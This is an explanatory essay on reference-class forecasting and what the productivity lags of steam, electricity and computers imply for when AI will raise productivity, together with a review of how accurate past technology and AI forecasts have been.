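# Reference-class forecasting when the actors have studied the reference class

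## What is reference-class forecasting, and what do past technologies predict for AI?

Reference-class forecasting means predicting how something will turn out from the results of similar past cases, called the reference class. The forecaster records what happened in each case and bases the prediction on the spread of results. More commonly, forecasters study the case itself by breaking it into parts, estimating how each part will go, and adding up the estimates. Planners have used reference-class forecasting mainly for the budgets of railways, roads and bridges. Economists and historians do something looser, with far fewer cases, when they predict the economic effects of artificial intelligence (AI) from those of steam power, electricity and computers.

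One difficulty with forecasting AI this way is that the firms, governments and AI laboratories whose decisions set the pace of AI's spread know the history of the earlier technologies, and many say they are acting on it. Judging how much that matters requires a base forecast, made from those histories before allowing for what people have learned from them.

### How the method works

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy. People planning a task picture the steps that lead to success and neglect how often similar tasks ran late or cost more than expected. As a remedy, they proposed starting from the record of similar tasks. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, a scholar of business strategy, later applied the idea to company decisions. They called the planner's own scenario the "inside view" and the record of comparable cases the "outside view", and by 2003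 they had turned the outside view into a procedure for managers.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher at Oxford who studies very large construction projects, applied the procedure to public works. The forecaster first chooses a class of past projects, wide enough to give usable statistics and narrow enough that its members are comparable. Next the forecaster works out how far each project's final cost departed from its estimate, which gives a distribution. The forecaster then places the new project in that distribution, normally near the middle unless solid evidence supports a different position. Planners call the resulting percentage increase in the budget the uplift.

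Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Un-fittest* (2013) reports cost overruns for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Adjusted for inflation, rail projects cost on average 44.7 percent more than the estimate at the time of the decision to build. Bridges and tunnels cost 33.8 percent more, and roads 20.4 percent.

Suppose a city wants a rail line and its engineers estimate the cost at $1 billion. The reference class is past rail projects, and adding their published average overrun of 44.7 percent as an uplift raises the budget to $1.447 billion. Now suppose the line is a guided busway, where buses run along a purpose-built concrete track. Officials could reasonably class it with rail or with roads. If they choose roads, the uplift falls to 20.4 percent and the budget to $1.204 billion. The choice of reference class changes the budget for the same project by $243 million.

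An average uplift also gives limited protection, because projects vary so much. The company behind the Channel Tunnel told investors that 10 percent was a reasonable allowance for surprises in construction, but according to Flyvbjerg the overrun was 80 percent. An uplift equal to the average overrun for bridges and tunnels would have covered less than half of that. A finance ministry that wants only a small chance of going over budget has to take its uplift from the upper part of the distribution of past overruns.

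All of this depends on the process that produced the past overruns still being at work. For transport projects it was, since Flyvbjerg found that cost estimates became no more accurate over the 70 years the data cover. He took this as evidence that the overruns came from optimism and from promoters understating costs to win approval, rather than from honest technical error, which experience should have reduced. The finding doesn't show whether projects stay within budget once officials add the uplift. A stable process and 258 finished projects make a good reference class, whereas AI forecasters have only a handful of cases and have to argue about which ones belong.

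### The class of general-purpose technologies

Most economists who forecast AI from history class it as a general-purpose technology. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg define such a technology by three criteria: it spreads to most sectors, it improves over time and so keeps lowering costs for its users, and it makes new products and processes easier to invent. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, use these criteria to compare electricity with computers. Electricity meets all three. A better bread oven, an example from Kishtainy (2025) in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, doesn't qualify because it helps only bakers.

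These criteria do not draw a sharp line, since most technologies meet each of them to some degree, as Jovanovic and Rousseau concede. Using slightly different criteria, the economist Richard Lipsey and two co-authors listed technologies from the waterwheel through railways and motor vehicles to lasers and the internet, and included ways of organising work such as mass production. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, found the length of such lists worrying and doubted that there had been so many separate revolutions. Steam, electricity and computers appear on nearly every list, and forecasters draw most of their regularities from those three.

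### The productivity lag

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, replied in 1990 with an article called "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electrical generator). He argued that someone looking at electricity in 1900 would have been just as puzzled. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes the figures showing that, some twenty years after Edison's light bulb, 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting and electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery.

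*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains what factories had to change as they moved from steam to electric power. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a room. The first factory owners to buy electric motors used them to turn the same shafts. In some textile mills, a single large motor drove more than a thousand looms. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft (group drive). Every machine got its own motor only in the last step, unit drive.

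Most of the gain came from unit drive. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order materials moved through it, and workers could alter one department without shutting down the rest. But an owner with a sound steam-era building had little reason to pull it down. David and Wright attribute the slow pace of electrification before the 1920s largely to this, and also to the price of power from regional utilities, which fell substantially only after 1914–17. Electricity's share of factory power then rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929.

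Productivity followed the same timetable. For about three decades, American manufacturing output per unit of combined labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, as one would expect from a technology that all of them used. Devine's longer series, for output per hour, shows a smaller acceleration, from 1.3 percent a year before 1919 to 3.1 percent after.

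The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to reorganise. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge of the 1920s to two largely independent developments, electrification and this change in the labour market. The familiar figure of about 40 years for electricity therefore partly reflects a war and a change in immigration law, and nobody can say what it would have been without them.

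Steam was slower. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, measured its effect with growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker into contributions from different sources:

growth of output per worker = (steam capital's share of income × growth of steam capital per worker) + (steam's weight in the economy × growth in steam's own efficiency) + everything else

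Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one horsepower of steam fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Across the 9.66 million horsepower in use, that saved about £37.7 million a year, or 1.84 percent of Britain's national income. Spread over forty years, the saving comes to about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. Steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830, and before then it added very little to growth. The early engines burned too much coal. A Watt engine needed 12.5 pounds of coal for work that a mid-nineteenth-century high-pressure engine did with 5. Crafts puts the lag between Watt's patent and steam's first large effect at about 80 years. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), the published version of the same study, dates steam's peak impact to about a hundred years after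 the patent.

Scholars disagree most about computers. Crafts estimates that information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth in 1974–90, more than steam ever added in Britain. On that view, Solow's puzzle arose because people expected too much. Kishtainy draws on this work to argue that societies have become better at exploiting new technologies, and that AI's effect should arrive sooner than those of steam and electricity did. Jovanovic and Rousseau, however, found that computers spread more slowly than electricity had, and that the slowdown in productivity growth was worse in the computer era. The two findings are compatible because Crafts isolated what computers contributed, while Jovanovic and Rousseau tracked adoption and the growth of the whole economy, which was weak for other reasons as well. But the claim that the lag is getting shorter depends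 a good deal on preferring Crafts's measure.

### Investment that first lowers measured productivity

Rebuilding factories around unit drive is an example of complementary investment, which is investment in the new skills, work processes, buildings and software that a technology needs before it yields benefits. Much of this spending never appears in official statistics as investment, and *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) works out how that omission affects measured productivity.

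A firm of 100 people might assign ten of them to redesign its work around a new technology. If sales are a tenth lower for a year while hours worked stay the same, measured output per hour also falls by a tenth. The ten have produced a better way of working, but statisticians do not count it as output. In later years the firm produces more, with no recorded investment to account for the increase, so the statistics overstate its productivity growth. A plot of measured productivity over time dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

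Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the model to American data and found large effects for software and smaller ones for computer hardware. Counting the missing investment put productivity 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. For AI, they found small but growing effects as of 2018. Part of the productivity lag therefore comes from investment that the official statistics leave out. The lag still affects workers waiting for raises and treasuries waiting for revenue, because uncounted investment, such as a redesigned workflow, doesn't give them money to spend.

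The J-curve is also relevant to another supposed regularity, that new technologies bring investment booms that end in busts. Britain opened its first major railway in 1830. By 1855 the capital in its railways equalled 30 percent of national income, and railway shares had gone through a speculative mania and a crash. Computer and internet shares crashed in 2000. Electricity fits the pattern less well. Jovanovic and Rousseau found no comparable sudden collapse of the stock market early in its era. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) suggests that investors in AI may be paying for the J-curve's later climb before the economy has come through the dip. If so, they could lose money by investing too early, even if they are right about the technology.

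### Which countries gain

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, draws a different lesson from the same histories. He holds that a country grows powerful by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, wherever it was invented, rather than by leading in the newest industries, as many scholars and officials have assumed. Economists call this spread diffusion.

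Ding discussed the cases in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview with Schneider. Cotton was Britain's glamorous industry, but the country pulled ahead of its rivals through the gradual spread of iron machinery across many trades, thanks to a large supply of technically literate machinists. Between 1870 and 1914, Germany led in chemicals, while the United States overtook Britain in efficiency by using interchangeable parts to make products ranging from sewing machines to bicycles. The Soviet Union trained many scientists but never computerised its economy at scale. Japan took large shares of the markets for consumer electronics and key semiconductor components in the 1980s, reached about 90 percent of American productivity, and stalled in the 1990s. Ding says Japan stalled because it trained too few software engineers to spread computers through the rest of the economy,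 but grants that fiscal and monetary policy mattered too.

Ding's thesis implies that countries should train many ordinary engineers and worry less about monopolising frontier research. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, draws the same lesson from Ding's book. For forecasters, the thesis puts the usual lag at four or five decades, in line with electricity, and implies that the country with the best AI laboratories may not be the first to see its productivity rise. The evidence is a small set of national histories, each with several plausible causes, and Ding's American case depends on interchangeable manufacturing, which is missing from the standard list of three technologies.

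### A base forecast for AI

Forecasting from these lags requires a rule for when a lag starts and ends. Here, each lag runs from around a technology's first commercial use until productivity growth visibly speeds up. For AI, the lag starts in 2012, around when deep neural networks, the method behind today's systems, went into commercial products such as speech recognition.

| Technology | Clock starts | Productivity speeds up | Lag | Same lag applied to AI |
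|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 1769, Watt's patent | About 1850, measured by steam's contribution to growth | About 80 years | About 2092 |
| Electricity (United States) | 1882, Edison's Pearl Street power station | 1919, measured by manufacturing productivity | 37 years | 2049 |
| Computers (United States) | 1952, a mainframe predicts the presidential election | Mid-1990s, measured by output per hour in the whole economy | About 43 years | About 2055 |

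The base forecast, from the middle value, is a visible rise in output per hour from AI in about 2055, with a range from about 2035 to the early 2090s. The late end comes from steam. Several ways of counting give a lag of 21 to 24 years, which sets the early end. Jovanovic and Rousseau start each era when the technology reaches a 1 percent share in the median industry, which moves the start to 1894 for electricity and 1971 for computers. The lag is then 21 years for electricity, counted to 1915, when they see measured productivity begin to rise, and 24 years for computers. Crafts's accounting gives computers a lag of 22 years even from 1952, if the lag is counted to the start of the 1974–90 period.

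Small changes in the assumptions move the forecast a long way. If we count from 2022, when ChatGPT was released, the middle date becomes 2065. If we count from 1980, when the Digital Equipment Corporation began using an early AI program to configure customers' orders, the middle date is 2023, which has already passed. A forecaster could also reasonably pair 2022 with the shorter lags, because ChatGPT began mass use, which makes 2022 more like 1894 for electricity than 1882. That gives a date in the mid-2040s. Using steam's peak as the end point moves the late end of the range to 2112.

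Removing a case from the reference class can make a forecast look more precise even though it rests on less evidence. A forecaster who drops steam because they think Georgian Britain is too remote to be informative is left with only two cases, which give dates of 2049 and 2055.

Three past cases support only a weak forecast. Assume that the past lags and AI's lag all come from the same process, and that there is no reason in advance to expect any one of them to be longer or shorter than the others. AI's lag is then equally likely to rank anywhere from shortest to longest of the four. It has a one in four chance of being shorter than all the past lags and a one in four chance of being longer, which leaves an even chance that it falls within their range. With *n* past cases, that chance is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). Five cases raise it to two in three, nineteen raise it to 90 percent, and Flyvbjerg's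 258 projects would raise it above 99 percent. Under these assumptions, AI's lag has an even chance of ending between 2049 and 2092. Extending the range back to 2035 raises the chance, but no formula gives the amount, because the extension comes from uncertainty about dates and adds no new cases.

Adding more technologies to the list would help less than the formula suggests. The assembly line spread along with electric motors in the 1920s, so counting them separately would count much of one event twice. The lists also include only technologies that succeeded, leaving out inventions that looked as promising in their first decade and then faded. We can therefore use them to estimate how long success took, but not how likely it was.

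### The dispute over the class

Researchers disagree about whether AI belongs in the same reference class as electricity and computers. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy about as much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and over decades, because organisations and institutions adapt slowly however fast the models improve. Their view fits the finding in Crafts's *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021) that such technologies had large effects only after a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity. Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI system that does the work of engineers and managers might carry out part of the complementary investment itself, such as redesigning a factory, which a dynamo could not do. An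 AI system that does AI research might also speed up its own improvement. Either would shorten the delays that produced the historical lags.

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that AI is beginning to look like a general-purpose technology, whose effects would come gradually and unevenly, but that it could prove to be a "revolutionary technology" if it ends up replacing human labour. A class of events on that scale might contain only the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution, and forecasters can't get a usable date from two cases, one of them prehistoric.

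Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, think the dispute over which reference class is right is fundamentally a philosophical one about history. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect advanced AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They think everyone in the debate has to take a position, openly or not, on three questions that science cannot settle: whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether long-run progress is exponential, steady or slowing.

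The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long argued about whether technological progress as a whole will keep accelerating. Both accept that a single technology follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat. Kurzweil thinks overall progress accelerates because each new technology starts a steeper curve. Modis thinks overall progress is itself an S-curve and will level off. Data from the rising part of the curve fit both accounts. Modis's more cautious model is not reliably more accurate. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent, but in the United States it is now around 92 percent.

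Fisher and Severini are persuasive about the long run but less so about the next ten or twenty years, when the two sides make different predictions. If AI is a normal general-purpose technology, firms will keep having to retrain people and rebuild processes before they see much benefit, and the leading users will pull far ahead of the rest. If AI can do that rebuilding, the gap between what models can do and what firms get from them should shrink quickly. Anyone can check which is happening. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed similar tests for runaway growth, and in December 2025 Kishtainy reported that the economy was far from meeting most of them.

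So far, though, evidence has not brought agreement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study that language models drafted and researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) traced part of the disagreement about AI timelines to differing definitions. The rest persisted among people with similar training who worked in the same organisations and looked at the same data. In a survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. That gap of 69 years is nearly as long as the lag for steam.

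The base forecast of 2055 therefore holds only if AI is a general-purpose technology like the others. A reader who thinks this is 70 percent likely still has no date for the other 30 percent, and can't get one by widening the range.

### When people know the pattern

The calculation with three cases assumed that AI's lag comes from the same process as the earlier lags. That assumption may be wrong even if AI belongs in the class, because the earlier actors had no record of such lags to consult. A mill owner in 1895 who bought a large motor to turn the old shafts could not look up what had happened to others who did the same. A manager buying AI systems today can read Devine and David, and may have learned about the dynamo at business school. Investors have changed too. Schneider said to Ding that a venture capital industry now exists and that everyone understands how much there is to gain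 from such technologies. Governments, in Kishtainy's phrase, are "armed with the experience of earlier industrial revolutions".

How much knowledge of past technologies could shorten the lag depends on what caused it. Some of electricity's delay was a failure of imagination, which a good history book can correct. In Devine's account, manufacturers of the 1890s saw electricity as a way to bring power to the factory and had not yet thought of using it to distribute power inside. But much of the delay came from serviceable buildings that were not worth replacing and from power that was still expensive, so an owner who knew how electrification would turn out would still have waited. Knowledge can also work in the other direction, if investors who have learned that general-purpose technologies eventually pay off all invest early. And the transport projects Flyvbjerg studied overran by as much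 at the end of 70 years as at the beginning, even though the record of past overruns kept growing.

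## How accurate have past technology forecasts been?

Flyvbjerg could measure cost overruns because every project had an estimate and a final bill. Technology forecasts are seldom as easy to check, and few researchers have scored them. Four sets of scores cover forecasts for a decade or more ahead, the time span that matters for a base forecast of 2055. The share of forecasts judged right ranges from 14 to 76 percent, partly because the scorers disagreed about what counts as right.

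### Four attempts to keep score

In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright scored the list in 2002, using eight judges from a range of scientific fields. They graded each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for a baffling one. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 percent passed, with an average grade of 2 or better. Business computers and direct satellite broadcasts did well, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives did badly.

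Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. Kahn and Wiener's wording could be read as a less confident claim, but they gave odds as high as five to one in favour on a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, so they must have thought those on the main list were even more likely.

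Fye and colleagues used a stricter rule in 2013. A forecast had to name a year, and it could miss by no more than 30 percent of its length, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. They worked from about 300 technology forecasts that a consultancy had analysed for the US Defense Department. Roughly 38 percent of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, as did 14 percent of longer ones. Under the same rule, a 2026 forecast that AI will visibly raise productivity in 2055 would count as right if the rise came between about 2046 and 2064.

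The same consultancy later applied the rule to subjects beyond technology, for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. It was possible to establish what had happened for 435 of them, of which 152 (35 percent) were right. Forecasts of population did best, at 41 percent, followed by technology at 37 percent. Forecasts about the economy, which would include a date for a productivity surge, did worst, at 18 percent. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did as well as those for ten, partly because the rule gives a 30-year forecast an 18-year window and a ten-year forecast a six-year window.

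*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the highest score, an average of 0.76 out of 1. Kott and Perconti, two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army technologists judged whether each technology existed. They counted a technology as existing if any country had a fully tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in even experimental use, and they could give partial credit for a forecast that was partly true.

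| Forecasts | Number scored | Test of a correct forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's list for the year 2000 | 100 | Average grade of 2 or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Technology forecasts more than ten years ahead | Part of a set of about 300 | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 14% |
| Documents on the economy, population, technology and resources | 435 | Same 30% rule | 35% |
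| Military technology in 2020 | 81 | Technology exists somewhere, with partial marks | 76% |

### How much the scoring matters

The last row is weak evidence that soldiers forecast better than economists. Kott and Perconti dropped statements too vague to assess, and rewrote "possible, if research succeeds" as an unconditional prediction that the technology would exist. Their judges scored the forecasts in 2018, two years before the deadline, and worked for the organisation that had the most use for the technologies. Some forecasts were also near-opposites, so at least one was likely to be scored as correct. For example, two sources predicted high-power lasers on combat aircraft, while a third expected no laser weapons on any ground or air platform.

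Kott and Perconti also used a measure that counted a forecast as successful if it pointed to a field in which research had advanced and was still attracting money, and 89 percent of the forecasts passed. Almost any forecast can pass that test if enough people keep working in the field. Individual futurists' records vary just as widely depending on who grades them. Supporters of Ray Kurzweil have put his accuracy at 86 percent, but a strict reading of the list behind that figure gives about 7 percent.

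Vague wording makes forecasts hard to score, even for careful researchers. A 1964 report from RAND, an American research institute, forecast that by 1984 soldiers would carry a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament". The bazooka, which fits that description, had entered service in 1942. Mullins's team assumed that they must have misunderstood the forecast. Of the forecasts they scored, 41 percent needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation, and they left out 325 others that they could not verify.

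The statistics don't support Mullins's further conclusion that every forecasting method beat an uninformed guess. The test assumed that each method was at least as good as a guess, which would succeed 21 percent of the time, and looked for strong evidence to the contrary. Finding none doesn't show that the methods were better. Expert opinion scored 17 percent, below the guess, though that gap could easily be chance. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend scored 49 percent on the same data, a difference too large to attribute to chance. However, 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND report, so the low expert score may reflect that report's weakness more than the ability of experts in general.

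Among events that happened, forecasting errors were split about equally between expecting them too soon and expecting them too late. Expert forecasts tended to be too late, with events happening on average six years before the predicted date. But Mullins had dates for only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the final analysis. Forecasts of events that still have not happened were too early, and they cannot be included in an average of dated errors. The even split therefore probably hides a tendency to expect things too soon.

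None of these scorers counted technologies that nobody had forecast, so a forecaster who named three easily predicted inventions and missed the most important one would still get a perfect score. Kott and Perconti call this omission perhaps the most serious limitation of their study.

### Why computing was easier

Across different judges and decades, forecasters did better on technologies that handle information than on technologies that move or destroy things. On the 1967 list, about 80 percent of the forecasts for computers and communications passed, compared with fewer than half in other fields. In the military set, forecasts for information technologies averaged 0.87 and those for physical technologies averaged 0.65. Forecasts for sensors scored 0.95, while those for weapons that fire at a visible target scored 0.50.

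Albright thought forecasts about computing and communications did better because the cost of both had been falling steadily for years by 1967. A forecaster could assume that the fall would continue and ask what people would do once computers were cheap. There was no similar trend to extrapolate for human hibernation. Trend forecasts also did well in Mullins's study, which fits this explanation, although Kott and Perconti consider the reasons for the gap far from obvious. The computing forecasts may also have been easier to fulfil. "Pervasive business use of computers", for example, requires only that firms buy existing machines in large numbers.

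Forecasting what a technology will be able to do is different from forecasting how much it will raise output per hour. Kahn and Wiener were right about business computers, but twenty years later Solow still couldn't see the effect of computers in the productivity figures. Anyone who wants to predict when AI will affect the economy needs to know how accurate past forecasts of technology's effect on productivity have been.

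### Forecasts by analogy with electricity

David's 1990 article made what is arguably the most successful forecast. Citing the slow electrification of factories as a precedent, he argued that the missing productivity gains from computers were only delayed. Growth in American output per hour picked up about five years later and averaged nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004.

The analogy also predicts dates fairly well. Someone who counted from 1952 and added electricity's 37-year lag would have forecast 1989 for computers, about six years too early but well within the 11-year margin that the 30 percent rule would allow. Adding steam's 80-year lag gives 2032, however, and nobody in 1952 had a good reason to prefer electricity to steam. A careful forecaster would have given the whole range from 1989 to 2032, which would have been correct but of little help to anyone deciding when to invest.

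The surge ended after a decade. In 2013 the economist Chad Syverson raised the possibility, without forecasting it, that computing would have a second wave, as electrification had in the 1930s after a lull. None came in the next nine years, and growth stayed at about 1.5 percent a year through the 2010s. Since mid-2022 it has run at about 2.2 percent, Syverson reports in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), an American think tank. He thinks AI may have contributed, but that the timing counts against it as the only initial cause, because the pickup began while spending on AI was still small.

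A pickup like this in output per hour for the whole economy could be the late arrival of computing's second wave or the first wave of AI, and this measure can't be used to distinguish between them. If it is the first wave of AI, it began only ten years after 2012, and the base forecast of 2055, with its early limit of 2035, was far too late.

Early in the 2020s Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, bet that American productivity would grow by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The measure is output per hour in private business outside farming. Robert Gordon, an economist long sceptical of such claims, took the other side. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, an essay by one of Brynjolfsson's business partners, Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged only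 1.1 percent in the 2010s, in effect extending the recent trend. Brynjolfsson replied with an analogy to earlier general-purpose technologies, arguing that AI was another and that its benefits would show up after a delay.

Brynjolfsson is probably ahead. Productivity jumped and then fell back during the pandemic, so the early years are hard to interpret. If growth averaged 1.5 percent a year from early 2020 to mid-2022, as in Syverson's figures for the 2010s, and has been 2.2 percent since, the running average by mid-2026 is about 1.95 percent. Brynjolfsson would then need only about 1.5 percent a year to win. If the early years averaged Gordon's 1.1 percent instead, the running average is almost exactly 1.8 percent, and he and Gordon are about level.

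Recent growth supports Brynjolfsson's forecast. Marketplace (2025) reported growth of 2.7 percent for 2024, and Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that he estimated about the same for 2025. He said the economy was moving from the investment phase to a "harvest phase", but that it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a trend.

Winning the bet would not prove that Brynjolfsson was right about AI. Daniel Rock, his co-author on the J-curve, thinks the gains so far come from the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is too new to show up in the figures. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Luck doubts that there is any lasting gain. He cites a Federal Reserve measure that shows almost no productivity growth over the year to early 2026, after removing the effect of working people and machines harder. The bet uses a simpler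 figure without this adjustment, so Brynjolfsson could win because of a strong business cycle.

### Base rates and the speed of AI

Forecasters who start from base rates (how often similar things have happened before) have done poorly at predicting AI in recent years. The best early record comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding results in earlier tournaments on world events. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much during four months of discussion.

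By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. Four concerned AI. Three of these were about performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of that at 2.3 percent and specialists at 8.6 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that, across all four questions, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened and specialists 24.6 percent.

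The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. As in the older studies, information technology progressed faster than expected and heavy equipment more slowly, so the forecasters were not simply pessimistic about technology. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend.

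Forecasters have since repeated the error. In late summer 2025 LEAP, an expert panel run by the same institute, estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a median forecast of 10 percent by 2027 and 20 percent by 2030. Many of the experts who gave low numbers cited the base rate of one problem solved in the 25 years since the prize began. Those who gave high numbers often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one.

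AI seems to have solved a prize problem in September 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, although formal validation could take several years. That delay may favour the doubters when the forecasts are scored. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication. He gave 2 percent for 2027, largely for that reason, and 40 percent for 2030. His 2027 forecast will probably score well even if the solution is correct, so a good score would tell us little about his view of AI.

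Todd compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of results. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but the score had reached 94 percent by September 2026.

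He attributes part of his error to predicting a rate between an older, slower trend and a faster one that began in 2024. Forecasters who use base rates often face this difficulty. They can take the rate from the past 25 years or from the past two, but they can't tell from the record which period the next two years will resemble.

People who forecast from inside the AI industry erred in the other direction, but by less. Todd found that what company leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly take over AI research, was also too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress in 2025 was roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75 percent. They were grading a scenario they had helped write, but they published the figures they had gotten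 wrong.

Scoring forecasts early makes people who expected slow progress look less accurate than they are, because a question about when something will happen can be resolved early only if it happens early. The 2025 gold medal counts against everyone who expected it in 2035, while events that are running late are not counted until their deadlines pass. This bias does not explain the errors in forecasts of test scores on a fixed date, which were also much too low.

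The size of the error also varied by subject. Forecasts of AI test scores were years behind. Forecasts of AI use at work were closer. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and he finds that they were right.

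The base forecast of 2055 concerns that last category, so its record is better than the results in mathematics would suggest. But the test has been easy, since nearly every view of AI allowed for a few quiet years.

Base-rate forecasters have since raised their estimates of how important AI will be by 2040. When LEAP repeated its question on this in spring 2026, superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters' most common answer moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century", the same level as electricity on the question's scale. The share of experts choosing that level rose from 38 to 53 percent. The superforecasters' median forecast for the longest software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the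 end of 2026 was 3.5 hours. A new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

### Whether the forecasts changed the outcomes

Very little in this record links a forecast's error to people's reactions to it. Mullins and the two Army scientists compared forecasts with events, but did not track who read the forecasts or what those readers did next. Some documents in Mullins's sample were warnings. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), for example, warned that growth in population and industry could end in collapse. If governments had heeded such a warning, the scorer would have recorded a failed forecast. But only three forecasts from that book could be scored, and two of them were right.

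The evidence of influence is stronger where the forecaster controlled the money. Two NASA documents on the future of space supplied 65 of Mullins's 435 forecasts. Of those 65, 34 (52 percent) came true, compared with 32 percent of the rest of the sample. NASA could fund many of the technologies it expected. But it also relied on trends, which do well anyway, so we cannot tell from these figures how much its budget contributed.

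AI tests raise a similar problem. A published test gives laboratories a target, and Hassabis was partly describing his own company's plans when he said a solution was close. None of the evidence suggests that a laboratory worked faster because superforecasters had doubted it.

Moore's law is the main candidate for a self-fulfilling technology forecast, one that becomes more accurate because people react to it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild, wrote that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and would continue to do so for at least ten years. In 1975 he changed the rate to about every two years. The industry stayed near that pace for decades, and many people in it believed it did so because everyone expected it to.

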